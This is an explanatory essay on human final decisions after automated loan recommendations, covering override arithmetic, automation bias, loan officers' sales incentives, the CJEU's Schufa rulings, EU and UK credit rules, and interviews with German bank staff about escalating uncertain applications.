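# Human final decisions after AI recommendations, and how distrust and sales incentives distort them in lending

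## What it means to put a person after an AI recommendation

Many organisations use software to assess a case and leave the binding choice to a person. A bank's scoring system recommends refusing a loan, and a loan officer decides. A hospital system marks a scan as suspicious, and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. The software's output on a case is the *recommendation*, and the binding choice of a person who has seen it is the *final decision*. This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop" because a person has to act before the output takes effect. Laws in Europe and elsewhere often count that person as a safeguard. Lending is a good test of whether the safeguard works, because lenders eventually learn whether the borrower repaid, and because the person deciding may distrust the system or gain from making the loan.

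### One loan application

In a hypothetical case, a nurse asks a bank for a $12,000 loan over three years and reports an income of $4,200 a month, rent of $1,100 and a car loan payment of $320. The bank adds a credit report that shows no missed payments but a court judgment from last year. With the new loan's instalment of about $390, the nurse would owe $1,810 a month, or 43% of income. A scoring model uses these facts to estimate a 9% chance of default. The bank automatically approves applications below 4% and declines those above 15%. The rest go to an analyst with a recommendation to approve if the estimate is below 8% and decline if it is above. The nurse's file therefore arrives marked "recommended decline".

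The analyst calls the nurse, who explains that the judgment came from a dispute with a former landlord and that the debt is now settled. The analyst finds this credible and approves the loan.

Real banks sort applications in much the same way. *Retail Lending*, a handbook that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) wrote for its examiners of US national banks, lists four results of an automated process: auto-approve, auto-decline, recommended approve and recommended decline. Most unsecured loan applications are decided automatically, partly because manual work is expensive. The recommended approvals and declines generally go to staff, so people mostly make the final decision on applications that are neither clear approvals nor clear declines.

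Income, rent and the credit report are *hard information*, which someone can record as data and a model can use. The landlord story is *soft information*, which is difficult to codify, and the analyst got it only by talking to the nurse. Soft information is probably the best reason to have an analyst, since a reviewer who sees exactly what the model saw can add little. Such a reviewer can still notice bad data, and an error in a credit report can move the score a long way. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank supervisor, warns in *Scoring and Modeling* (2007) that a scoring model's output is only as good as its input. But soft information is hard for anyone else to check, so an officer who wants to approve a loan for other reasons can usually find a story to support the approval.

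### Where the person can stand

The analyst in the nurse's case came in after the AI's output, and only because the decision was close. Lenders can also place a person elsewhere in the process, which gives that person quite different work.

A person can judge *before* seeing the AI's recommendation. In the experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants made an initial choice, then saw a recommendation from an AI with 85% accuracy, and could switch if the two differed. An analyst could similarly write down "approve" or "decline" before opening the score, which would leave a record of their unaided judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses such before-and-after pairs to distinguish people who gave up a correct judgment for wrong advice from people who kept a wrong judgment despite correct advice.

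A person can review every output. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes a bank in which a loan officer or risk manager looks at each recommendation, considers circumstances such as a recent job change, and approves or overrides it. This is thorough, but if the model is accurate, most recommendations need no correction.

A lender can send a person *only uncertain cases*, which is called *escalation*. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of this for consumer credit. When the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, "selective abstention" hides the prediction and the officer decides unaided, while "selective friction" shows the prediction with a yellow warning flag. The measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p), which is 0 when p is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 50%. For the nurse, whose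 p is 9%, it is 0.44. A lender would need to adapt this measure because its close calls are near its own cut-off (8% in the example), not near 50%. Sargeant and colleagues prefer the flag on legal grounds but leave open whether it improves decisions.

Escalation also assumes that the system will hand cases over. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists this assumption among the flawed ones about oversight, because a system can register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody built in a way to defer.

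A person can judge a case in parallel with the AI, without seeing its output. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Across 10 datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, this was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice before deciding. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. None of the datasets concerned lending (they ranged from skin cancer to fake news headlines), and the researchers recombined recorded judgments instead of running the procedure live, so I would not apply the accuracy figure to a bank.

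Finally, a person can review the decision *on appeal*, after it has taken effect. In lending, appeals can only correct mistaken refusals, because nobody appeals against a loan they should not have been given.

People use the terms for human involvement in AI decisions loosely. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026), for example, reserves "human in the loop" for systems that work alone and escalate exceptions to a person, and uses "AI in the loop" where an expert does the main work with the software's help. Asking what the person sees and when is safer than relying on the label.

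### Overrides and the ways they go wrong

An *override* is a final decision that differs from the recommendation. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024; underwriting chapter dated March 2007) distinguishes two kinds. In a low-side override, such as the analyst's approval of the nurse, the lender approves an applicant who fails the system's criteria. In a high-side override, the lender declines an applicant who meets them.

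Lenders can make a *wrongful approval*, which is a loan to someone who then fails to repay, or a *wrongful rejection*, which is a refusal to lend to someone who would have repaid. Overriding the AI's recommendation can cause or correct either error.

*Automation bias* means following a system's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. Experiments have also found plenty of *algorithm aversion*, which means relying on an algorithm less than its accuracy warrants. A high or low rate of agreement with the system doesn't by itself show either problem, because someone who follows a nearly perfect system 99% of the time may be behaving sensibly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*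 (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that depends on whether people can "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and act on the difference.

Lending adds an *agency problem*, a conflict between the interests of the person who decides and those of their employer. It typically comes from a *volume incentive*, meaning pay, targets or status that depend on the number or size of the loans an officer makes. The OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026) warns examiners that pay based solely on loan production can lead to unsupported risk-taking, for instance when officers compromise on loan quality to meet their goals.

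### The arithmetic

Whether a reviewer helps comes down to three numbers. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those wrong ones that the person corrects, and f the share of right ones that the person overturns. Without the person, accuracy is 1 − e. With the person it is (1 − e)(1 − f) + e·c. Subtract, and the change is

**e·c − (1 − e)·f**

All the lending figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 applications with e = 10%, c = 40% and f = 5%. The system gets 100 wrong and 900 right. The reviewer corrects 40 of the wrong recommendations but makes 45 of the correct ones wrong. Accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%, even though the reviewer leaves 95% of the correct recommendations alone.

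The reviewer breaks even when f equals e·c/(1 − e), which here is 0.04/0.9, or about 4.4%. If the bank buys a better model that lowers e to 5%, and the reviewer's c stays at 40%, the break-even f drops to 0.02/0.95, or about 2.1%. The better model leaves fewer errors to catch and more good recommendations to spoil. A reviewer who was nearly harmless with the old model therefore does real damage with the new one, correcting 20 recommendations per 1,000 and spoiling about 48.

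A reviewer can make more mistakes and still improve accuracy if the bank escalates only doubtful cases. If 30% of the recommendations in those cases are wrong, a reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong ones can overturn up to about 17% of the right ones before the review adds more errors than it removes.

Luck also limits c, however skilled the reviewer is. A borrower with a 5% chance of default will sometimes default, and the recommendation to lend then counts toward e as an error, although nobody could have predicted the default.

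The findings of Berger and colleagues allow a rough calculation with real people. In their data the AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases the AI was right and the person initially disagreed; people then adopted the correct advice only 34% of the time, which spoils about 14 cases in every 100. In 13% of cases the AI was wrong and the person initially disagreed, and people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, which rescues about 10. On those averages c is around 45% and f around 18%, and the person costs more accuracy than they add. (The calculation ignores people who began by agreeing with the AI and then changed their minds, and in some of the datasets people with advice did beat the AI alone.)

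Raising c while lowering f is hard because the two tend to move together. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with AI advice that was right in 75% of trials. Some participants also saw the separate assessments behind the advice, one from the photographs and one from the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, although agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. People who trust advice more for this kind of reason spoil fewer good recommendations but correct fewer bad ones.

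Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people pick out signals from noise, separates sensitivity from threshold. Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives its formula, in this notation, as d′ = Φ⁻¹(c) − Φ⁻¹(f), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold is how much doubt it takes before the person overrides. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), prior beliefs and the perceived costs of errors and interventions affect how an overseer interprets the evidence, so they would presumably move the threshold.

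The reviewer with c = 40% and f = 5% has a d′ of about 1.39. If the reviewer keeps the same skill but becomes more reluctant to override the AI, so that f falls to 1%, c falls to about 17%. The reviewer then corrects 17 cases and spoils 9, a net gain of 8. If the reviewer instead becomes generally distrustful, so that f rises to 10%, c rises to about 54%. The reviewer then corrects 54 cases and spoils 90, a net loss of 36. A manager who counted only the corrected cases would rate the distrustful reviewer higher.

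### Unequal costs, distrust and sales targets

So far every mistake has counted the same. For a lender they differ, and a bank already weighs them when it sets its cut-off score: the FDIC describes the choice as a balance between the revenue from extra approvals and the cost of extra bad loans. Suppose a wrongful approval costs the bank $5,000 and a wrongful rejection costs it $1,000 in lost profit. An override towards approval then pays only if it is right more than five times in six. An override towards rejection pays if it is right more than once in six. (This is the bank's account. The refused applicant's loss does not appear in it.)

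Of the 1,000 applications, the system approves 740, of which 40 will default, and rejects 260, of which 60 would have repaid. The original reviewer (c = 40%, f = 5%) and the reluctant and distrustful reviewers, with the rates just given, each apply their own rates evenly to both groups. A last reviewer, who has a volume incentive, makes as many good and bad overrides as the original one, but mostly towards approval. This reviewer corrects 36 of the 60 wrongful rejections and overturns 40 of the 200 right rejections, but corrects only 4 wrongful approvals and overturns only 5 right approvals.

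| Reviewer | Corrected | Spoiled | Change in correct decisions | Loans made | Change in the bank's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 740 | $0 |
| Reluctant | 17 | 9 | +8 | 738 | about +$28,000 |
| Original | 40 | 45 | −5 | 723 | +$19,000 |
| Distrustful | 54 | 90 | −36 | 701 | about −$29,000 |
| Volume incentive | 40 | 45 | −5 | 807 | −$149,000 |

The original reviewer lowers accuracy but still makes the bank money, because stopping 16 bad loans saves more than turning away 35 good customers loses. General distrust raises f in both directions. The distrustful reviewer refuses 70 applicants who would have repaid and approves 20 who will not, twice the original numbers. Under the volume incentive, the officer makes 84 more loans with the same accuracy as the original reviewer, but the bank's small profit becomes a large loss.

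More training in reading scores would not obviously help that last reviewer, who may already know which recommendations are right. A sales target affects the reviewer's intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses a list of four things an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions.

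Such distortion is also easy to miss in the statistics. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests that organisations track measures such as override frequency and error detection rate, and that they record and analyse every override. The original reviewer and the one with the volume incentive both override 85 times and catch 40 errors, so those two measures would not distinguish them. The bank has to look at the direction of each override and at what happened to the loan afterwards. It can do this for approvals, given time. But the 35 good applicants whom the original reviewer refused never got a loan from the bank, so it has no repayment record that would show the mistake.

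## The Schufa ruling and the laws that ask for a human decision

A wrongly refused applicant has more reason than the bank to look for the mistake. The leading European judgment on credit scores came about because an applicant in Germany tried to find out why a lender had turned her down. The dispute was over whether the software that produced the score or the bank that acted on it had made the decision.

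### A refused loan and a secret formula

A lender refused a loan to the applicant, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit bureau. SCHUFA sells scores that estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. It places the person in a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group did. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

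The case depended on that last point. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score automatically and that the bank then made the decision without automating it.

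The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score itself could be the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, the CJEU ruled that it could, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

Article 22 has three conditions. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, as producing a score does. Third, it must significantly affect the person. On this point, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases.

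The Court also had a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. She could demand one from the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The ruling does not outlaw scoring. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. As the National Law Review explained, the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contains a valid exception. The Wiesbaden judges had already seriously doubted this, because the German provision regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

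### A bank whose staff confirm scores

Before the ruling, a bank could argue that Article 22 did not apply to it or its credit bureau as long as an employee approved each refusal. That argument now fails for a bureau's score if the employee nearly always follows the score. The bank can then treat the process as automated, rely on one of the exceptions and provide the required safeguards. If the exception is a contract or consent, these include at least the applicant's right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Alternatively, the bank can make sure that the score is only one of several considerations, as some German banks try to do by sending uncertain applications to an analyst.

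It is less certain how the ruling applies to a bank that calculates its own scores. The Court stressed that its case involved three parties, and much of its reasoning concerned the gap between the bureau and the lender, which does not exist when one company both calculates the score and makes the decision. Still, it would be odd if a clerk's routine confirmation counted for more because the score came from the same bank, and a cautious bank would probably not rely on the difference.

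The judgment sets no threshold for "strongly". The only evidence it mentions is how often a low score leads to a refusal, which is a poor measure of the quality of the human review. At the invented bank from the previous section, the system rejects 260 of 1,000 applications. The reluctant reviewer confirms about 95% of those rejections, the original reviewer 87%, the distrustful reviewer 80% and the reviewer with a volume incentive only 71%. By this measure, the reviewer with a volume incentive looks the most independent of the system, but that reviewer also costs the bank $149,000. The reluctant reviewer looks the least independent, but is the only one of the four who makes the decisions more accurate.

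### What the applicant can ask to know

In a second case, C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the assessment worked, the bureau disclosed a score that showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the intervals within which different data produced the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what she was told. In February 2025, the CJEU instead held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her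 data. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step would meet that standard.

The Court suggested telling applicants how far different data would have changed the result. A lender might tell the nurse in the earlier example, "Without last year's court judgment, we would have estimated your risk of default at 6% and recommended approval." This is less complete than a formula with forty coefficients but much more useful, because the nurse would know to bring proof that the debt was settled.

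A company can also no longer withhold the information just by calling it a trade secret. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

The Court reasoned that the explanation is meant to let people contest the decision. But the right to an explanation comes from a GDPR provision on automated decisions, so a bank whose analysts decide for themselves owes the applicant less under that provision than a bank whose analysts only click "confirm".

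### What newer rules require of the reviewer

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules on the human role. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, here the bank, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

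Lenders do not have to comply until 2 December 2027, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 14 covers what overseers are able to do, but it does not require anyone to measure whether they correct more recommendations than they make worse.

The new Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, already applies. Member states had to adopt national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2023). The directive binds lenders through those national laws, so the details and the actual start can differ between countries. Austria has a new consumer credit act, according to the retail association Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026). Spain was late, and in October Qué!'s *Bruselas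 da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported that Brussels had given the country two months to adapt its rules.

Article 18 of the directive, in the text from the Council of the EU, gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. This is much broader than the GDPR's "solely", so a bank cannot avoid the requirement by having staff confirm each score. Applicants can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, express their views, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant about the automated processing, the right to human assessment and the procedure for contesting the result.

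Two other paragraphs of Article 18 limit how the reviewer can use soft information. The lender must verify the information behind its assessment, where necessary against independently verifiable documents, and may lend only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. If the nurse's bank were in the EU, the analyst could not approve the loan merely because the landlord story sounded credible. The analyst would probably need to see a receipt or settlement letter and then revise the assessment. These rules make it harder for an officer to invent a reason for a loan, but they also prevent lenders from relying on some true explanations that nobody can document.

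The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR and shifted the test from whether a person took part in a decision to how much they contributed. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. But the Act also permits most automated decisions, including significant ones, if the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

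US federal law gives loan applicants no general right to a human decision. Instead, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Telling someone that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The official interpretation also covers the nurse's situation, where the score led to neither approval nor rejection and an analyst then refused the application. In that case, the reasons must come from both the score and the analyst's assessment.

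### Whether reviewers can do what the rules assume

The European and British rules rely on a person who can recognise a bad recommendation and will act on it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies, including bills, statutes, official guidance and court cases, and found that they seldom cited evidence that oversight works. He read the research as showing that people cannot reliably perform the oversight functions the policies give them.

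Green's second objection follows from this. If a law permits an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it, and the person cannot do the job, the law makes a flawed algorithm acceptable without fixing it. The agency and the vendor can then blame the employee when something goes wrong. Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the system.

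The first objection is too broad for lending. As the arithmetic in the previous section showed, whether a reviewer helps depends on how good the recommendations are and which ones the reviewer sees. A bank can at least partly check this against repayments.

The second is harder to answer, because it holds even when the reviewer is useful. Suppose one bank has a poor model that gets 30% of its recommendations wrong, and a reviewer who corrects 40% of these while spoiling 5% of the good ones. Accuracy rises from 70% to 78.5%. Another bank has a model that is right 90% of the time and lets it decide alone. A rule that looks only for a person would trouble the second bank and leave the first one in peace, although the first makes more than twice as many mistakes. (Green wrote about governments, and a private lender has no obvious equivalent of public approval. A supervisor could still demand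 the evidence.)

The *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), which described the mammogram experiment, raises similar doubts. It lists 12 mistaken assumptions: two about the technology, seven about how people and technology interact, and three about how people behave. The paper comes from the technology unit of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, and does not represent a policy position.

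One of the 12 is that operators have the authority to decide. An operator may officially have this authority but hesitate to use it, for fear of what will happen if the system later proves right. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers, fearing scrutiny from above, discouraged or prohibited overrides.

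Another assumption is that operators have "fitting intentions", meaning they try to reduce the risks to the people affected. The paper's example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Employees were supposed to review the notices, and they had the power and knowledge to stop a wrong one. But many processed notices without proper review, because internal policies and targets put the number of notices above their accuracy.

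The Robodebt targets are the closest parallel to a loan officer's sales target, but they encouraged staff only to agree with the system. A lending target encourages officers to accept the system's approvals and override its rejections, so a bank that looks only for excessive agreement will miss the overrides. Company interests can also influence decisions without an explicit target. The EDPS mentions a Commission experiment on lending and hiring in which professionals tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

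The paper also casts doubt on explanations as a remedy. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations did more harm when they came with limited but easily understood explanations. The CJEU requires simple explanations for applicants. Applicants read them to find something to dispute, but a busy reviewer may read the same text as a reason to agree, so a bank should not assume that one explanation will serve both.

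### The proposed remedies

When a decision isn't urgent, the EDPS suggests that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's output. It also recommends giving reviewers enough time for each case, training them with examples of the system's failures, and protecting staff who override the system. A second person can check important decisions, either after the first reviewer or independently. The AI Act requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, not for credit.

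A more demanding test would borrow from airport security, where software inserts fictitious threats into X-ray images to keep screeners alert and show them what they missed. A bank could do something similar with old applications whose outcomes it knows, attaching wrong recommendations to some of them. It could then directly estimate how often each reviewer corrects bad recommendations and how often each wrongly overrides good ones. But reviewers couldn't call these applicants, so the test would miss whatever they gain from such conversations.

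The paper also proposes a default rule that fits well with the Schufa ruling. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding. That would remove the legal advantage of having a token reviewer, and it might also make banks more honest about which decisions people really make.

Most of these measures help a reviewer who wants to get the decision right. To encourage that intention, the EDPS recommends clear roles, ethical training and a culture of accountability. It recognises that profit targets can undermine oversight and recommends fair wages, but it does not propose a way to calculate a reviewer's pay.

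### Reasons for a human decision other than accuracy

Someone could accept all of this and still want a person to decide. Green does not recommend that governments rely on algorithms alone, and he gives several reasons for human judgment. Some decisions involve ethical questions or circumstances the rules don't cover, and treating people as individuals then requires someone to consider their case. People also tend to find it dehumanising when an algorithm evaluates them. Due process requires that they receive notice of a decision and can inspect and challenge it.

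These are good reasons to give applicants a person they can reach, but they give much less support to having an employee silently confirm a score before the refusal goes out. An analyst who never calls does nothing for the nurse's dignity, and the nurse cannot contest a judgment without knowing that someone made one. On these grounds, the Consumer Credit Directive, which lets applicants ask for a person, is better than a rule that only requires someone to approve each output.

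Review at the applicant's request is also safer for applicants, since only refusals are reviewed. It can still lead to loans that borrowers can't repay, which hurts them as well as the bank. It helps only those who ask, and people with little time, or little confidence in dealing with banks, may never ask.

Accountability is a limited argument for human final decisions. A named person who can explain a refusal and change it is valuable, but a human operator can also end up absorbing the blame for a system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The EDPS paper calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish. An analyst's signature mostly protects the bank if the bank gives the analyst ninety seconds per file and a model that nobody has explained.

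### The reviewer's pay

GDPR Article 22, Article 14 of the AI Act and the UK provisions on meaningful involvement do not address how an organisation pays the person who reviews its system. An officer with a volume incentive could understand the model, know about automation bias and have full authority to override, and so satisfy every condition in Article 14. Giving that officer more authority would worsen the distortion caused by the incentive.

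The Consumer Credit Directive addresses pay in a separate article from the one on human intervention. Under Article 32(3), lenders' pay policies for staff who assess creditworthiness must avoid conflicts of interest, "in particular" by ensuring that pay does not depend on "the number or proportion of accepted applications". This would rule out a bonus for each approved loan or for keeping the approval rate low. The EU's 2014 mortgage directive contains almost the same wording.

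The rule applies to consumer credit, not business loans, and lenders may adapt it to their size and the complexity of their activities. The express ban mentions the number and proportion of approvals but not their value. A bonus on the total amount lent would seem to conflict with the general duty to avoid conflicts of interest, but a lender could dispute that. Promotion and standing in the office can also depend on sales without appearing in any pay policy. Article 32(4) adds that the pay of staff who advise consumers on credit must not depend on sales targets. Staff who neither assess nor advise are covered only by a broader duty that their pay must not prevent the lender from acting honestly and taking account of consumers' interests. A branch manager who does neither job but earns a bonus on new loans could therefore still pressure the analyst who reviews them.

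In the US, Regulation Z prohibits mortgage lenders from paying loan originators according to a loan's terms, such as its interest rate, because that would reward them for steering borrowers into expensive loans. It expressly allows lenders to pay originators a fixed percentage of the amount lent. Originators paid this way have no reason to favor expensive loans, but they still have a strong reason to favor making a loan over refusing one.

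## German banks that send uncertain applications to an analyst

Many German banks let software decide clear loan applications and send doubtful ones to a specialist. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examines how this works for consumer loans of up to about €1 million. The researchers, most of them at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, held a roundtable of 13 experts and then 13 interviews with 19 people. Ten worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to auditing and IT. The others included debt counsellors, lawyers, financial researchers, staff of SCHUFA and representatives of BaFin, the German financial supervisor.

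These interviews can show how people in the industry describe the process and where they think it goes wrong, but not whether the analysts decide well, because the researchers measured no loan outcomes. The sample is also narrow. At least four of the lenders' employees came from one bank, HypoVereinsbank, according to the interview list in the team's longer German report, *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (2025). The fieldwork ran from May to September 2024, according to HIIG's project page, *human in the loop*, so some banks have probably changed their systems since.

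### From the application to the traffic light

A customer applies online or in a branch, where a front-desk adviser can help with the form. This help matters because interviewees often named applicants' input errors as an obstacle to getting a loan. The bank's internal rating uses income, spending and account history. An external score, usually SCHUFA's, adds information such as missed payments and the number of credit cards and current loans. The bank's software applies management's rules to this information and shows the adviser a coloured light.

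A green light means the adviser should generally approve the loan, and a red light means the adviser should reject it. In both cases the adviser has practically no discretion. The software shows the score behind the light only on request, and advisers rarely look it up. Someone more senior reconsiders a red light only if the adviser spots an exception or the customer expressly asks. A yellow light means the software has reached no clear recommendation. The adviser can then add a non-binding opinion and pass the file to a risk analyst, who makes the final decision.

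The analyst sees the automated rating and everything else the bank knows about the customer, and may override the rating in either direction. A yellow case would therefore probably count as a human decision under the Schufa ruling, but a red light that an adviser merely passes on probably would not.

Interviewees said that analysts usually decide one or two cases a day, which leaves time to check whether the information is plausible. At that pace, a bank with 100 uncertain applications a day would need 50 to 100 analysts, so the figure probably describes large loans better than ordinary instalment credit. According to BaFin's *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023), some lenders fully automate instalment loans and involve staff only for new customers, for example to document the rating and enter the terms in the contract. BaFin found no fully automated mortgage lending, because employees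 have to verify the data and the property's value.

### Rules that some staff take for AI

Interviewees who knew the technology told Züger and colleagues that the software follows rules and does not use machine learning, in which a program derives patterns from data. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) also describes the usual systems as following rigid if-then rules. Such a rule might turn the light red if an applicant's income after fixed costs is less than the monthly instalment.

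BaFin's account differs somewhat. It found that automated lending decisions typically rely on logistic regression, which it counts as machine learning. Logistic regression estimates a probability, such as the risk of default, as

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ**

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as income, and each b is a weight that the bank or its supplier estimates from past loans. The disagreement may be mostly about what counts as a rule. If a bank estimates the weights once and its managers then set the values of p at which the light changes colour, an employee could reasonably call the whole system a set of rules. BaFin also drew on its data about smaller institutions, whereas several of the interviewees worked for large banks. "Mostly rules" is probably a fair description of how the light gets its colour, but a less accurate one of the scores behind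 it.

Managers explained that these systems follow rules, but some people who use them every day believed they were working with AI. One adviser at HypoVereinsbank was unsure but thought the bank's system probably was AI. HIIG warns that employees who misunderstand a system may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

If a rule turned the light red, someone at the bank can find the rule and ask whether it suits this customer. Complex models often allow no comparable check. According to a white paper from SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, flexible models often predict better but make it hard to explain why an applicant received a particular score. An adviser who mistakes rules for AI may therefore never ask the IT department a question it could answer quickly. Whether a system counts as AI also matters legally, because the AI Act's oversight duties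 apply only to systems that meet its very broad definition of AI, while the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to simple rules as well.

### Customers who do not fit the form

The same HypoVereinsbank adviser, who mainly serves business customers, also gave examples of human judgment. In one, parents on parental leave wanted a mortgage. The adviser had not expected the bank to agree, but a caseworker found their situation understandable and said to process the application manually.

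In another case, a man had accepted a severance offer. His pension would start in ten months, and the severance pay was enough for him and his partner to live on until then. The software registered only that he had no income, which leads to a negative recommendation. The adviser said that a person had to assess such a case, but didn't say whether the couple got their loan.

Much of the information the bank needed in these cases was hard rather than soft, since it could be documented with a severance agreement, a pension notice or an employer's letter confirming a return date. The software went wrong because it had no field for income that starts later. The adviser made a similar complaint about online applications, which often ask only for fixed items and have no free-text box. If a bank added a field for future income and requested proof, it could decide many of these applications correctly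 without an analyst. The two cases are therefore better evidence that the forms were badly designed than that analysts judge well, though a bank would still need people for circumstances nobody had anticipated.

The adviser also described cases in which a customer's application looks sound, but someone in the credit department objects that the bank once had a default in the customer's sector and therefore won't lend. The adviser said that such objections were common and that a machine would not make them because it uses only figures.

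A single default is weak evidence against a sector. Suppose the bank expects 3% of such loans to default and gives this expectation as much weight as experience with 100 loans. It makes ten loans in sector X, and one defaults. A Bayesian update gives (3 + 1)/(100 + 10), or about 3.6%, which might justify a slightly higher interest rate but hardly a refusal. The colleague may have known more about the sector than the adviser mentioned. Advisers also work with customers who want loans, so they probably notice needless refusals more readily than reckless approvals.

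A financial researcher told the team about a similar practice. At a conference, a bank's representative had said that the bank refuses even a consumer loan that looks good on paper if the employee has a bad gut feeling about it. This is second-hand evidence about one bank. The bank cannot check whether these feelings were right, because it never made the loans and so has no repayments to look at.

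### What the person is there to do

An adviser who helps with a form and an analyst who decides a doubtful case are both "in the loop", but they do very different jobs. The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that a person can have in an automated process:

| Role | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Correct errors and bias, or adapt the output to the situation |
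| Resilience | Take over when the system fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision more legitimate |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility or liability |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has dealt with the matter, or represent human values |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job |
| Interface | Help people to use the system |

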